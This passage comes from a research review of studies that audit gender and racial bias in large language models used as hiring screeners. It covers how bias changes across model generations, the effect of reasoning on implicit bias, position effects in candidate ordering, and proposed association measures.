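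Hiring bias also varies with when a model was released. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models released over three years, with 24,024 pairs of applications for each. Each model acted as a hiring manager and answered yes or no to whether a candidate should get a phone interview. Racial bias reversed direction between generations of models, and gender bias followed the same pattern. The audit did not measure the models' occupational associations, but if these stayed as stable as the post-training studies suggest, they could not have predicted the reversal.

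A model can show gender stereotypes and also favour women overall. *Hire Me or Not?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used 73,500 prompts to test occupation decisions in versions of RoBERTa, GPT and Llama. All three families showed gender stereotypes, but in further analysis GPT-4o-mini favoured women. This fits the idea that stereotyped associations are separate from a general preference for women, although the study did not use one to predict the other.

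Large hiring audits could test whether associations predict hiring decisions if researchers added an association measure. *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) used 332,044 real job advertisements from India, which should be varied enough to compare hiring gaps across occupations. A researcher could give the same models a story prompt for each occupation and check whether occupations whose stories had more female characters also had larger advantages for female candidates. Rozado's 70 professions would also suit this test. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which changed only the names on CVs, explicitly excluded word associations.

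Of the studies in this section, only the one by Bai and colleagues scored associations separately and used them to predict decisions in the same model. Those scores may not apply to a model that reasons before answering. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models the same word test and found that reasoning reduced the bias in some cases but not others. An employer's system might reason about every CV, so researchers would need to measure associations with reasoning switched on as well.

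The order of the candidates can also affect a model's choices. *Can AI Judge You?* cites a 2026 audit of hiring, lending and medical triage in which ties and preferences for one position in a list were as important as the demographic effects. If a model often picks whichever CV comes first, an association score will predict its choices poorly unless researchers show it each pair of CVs in both orders.
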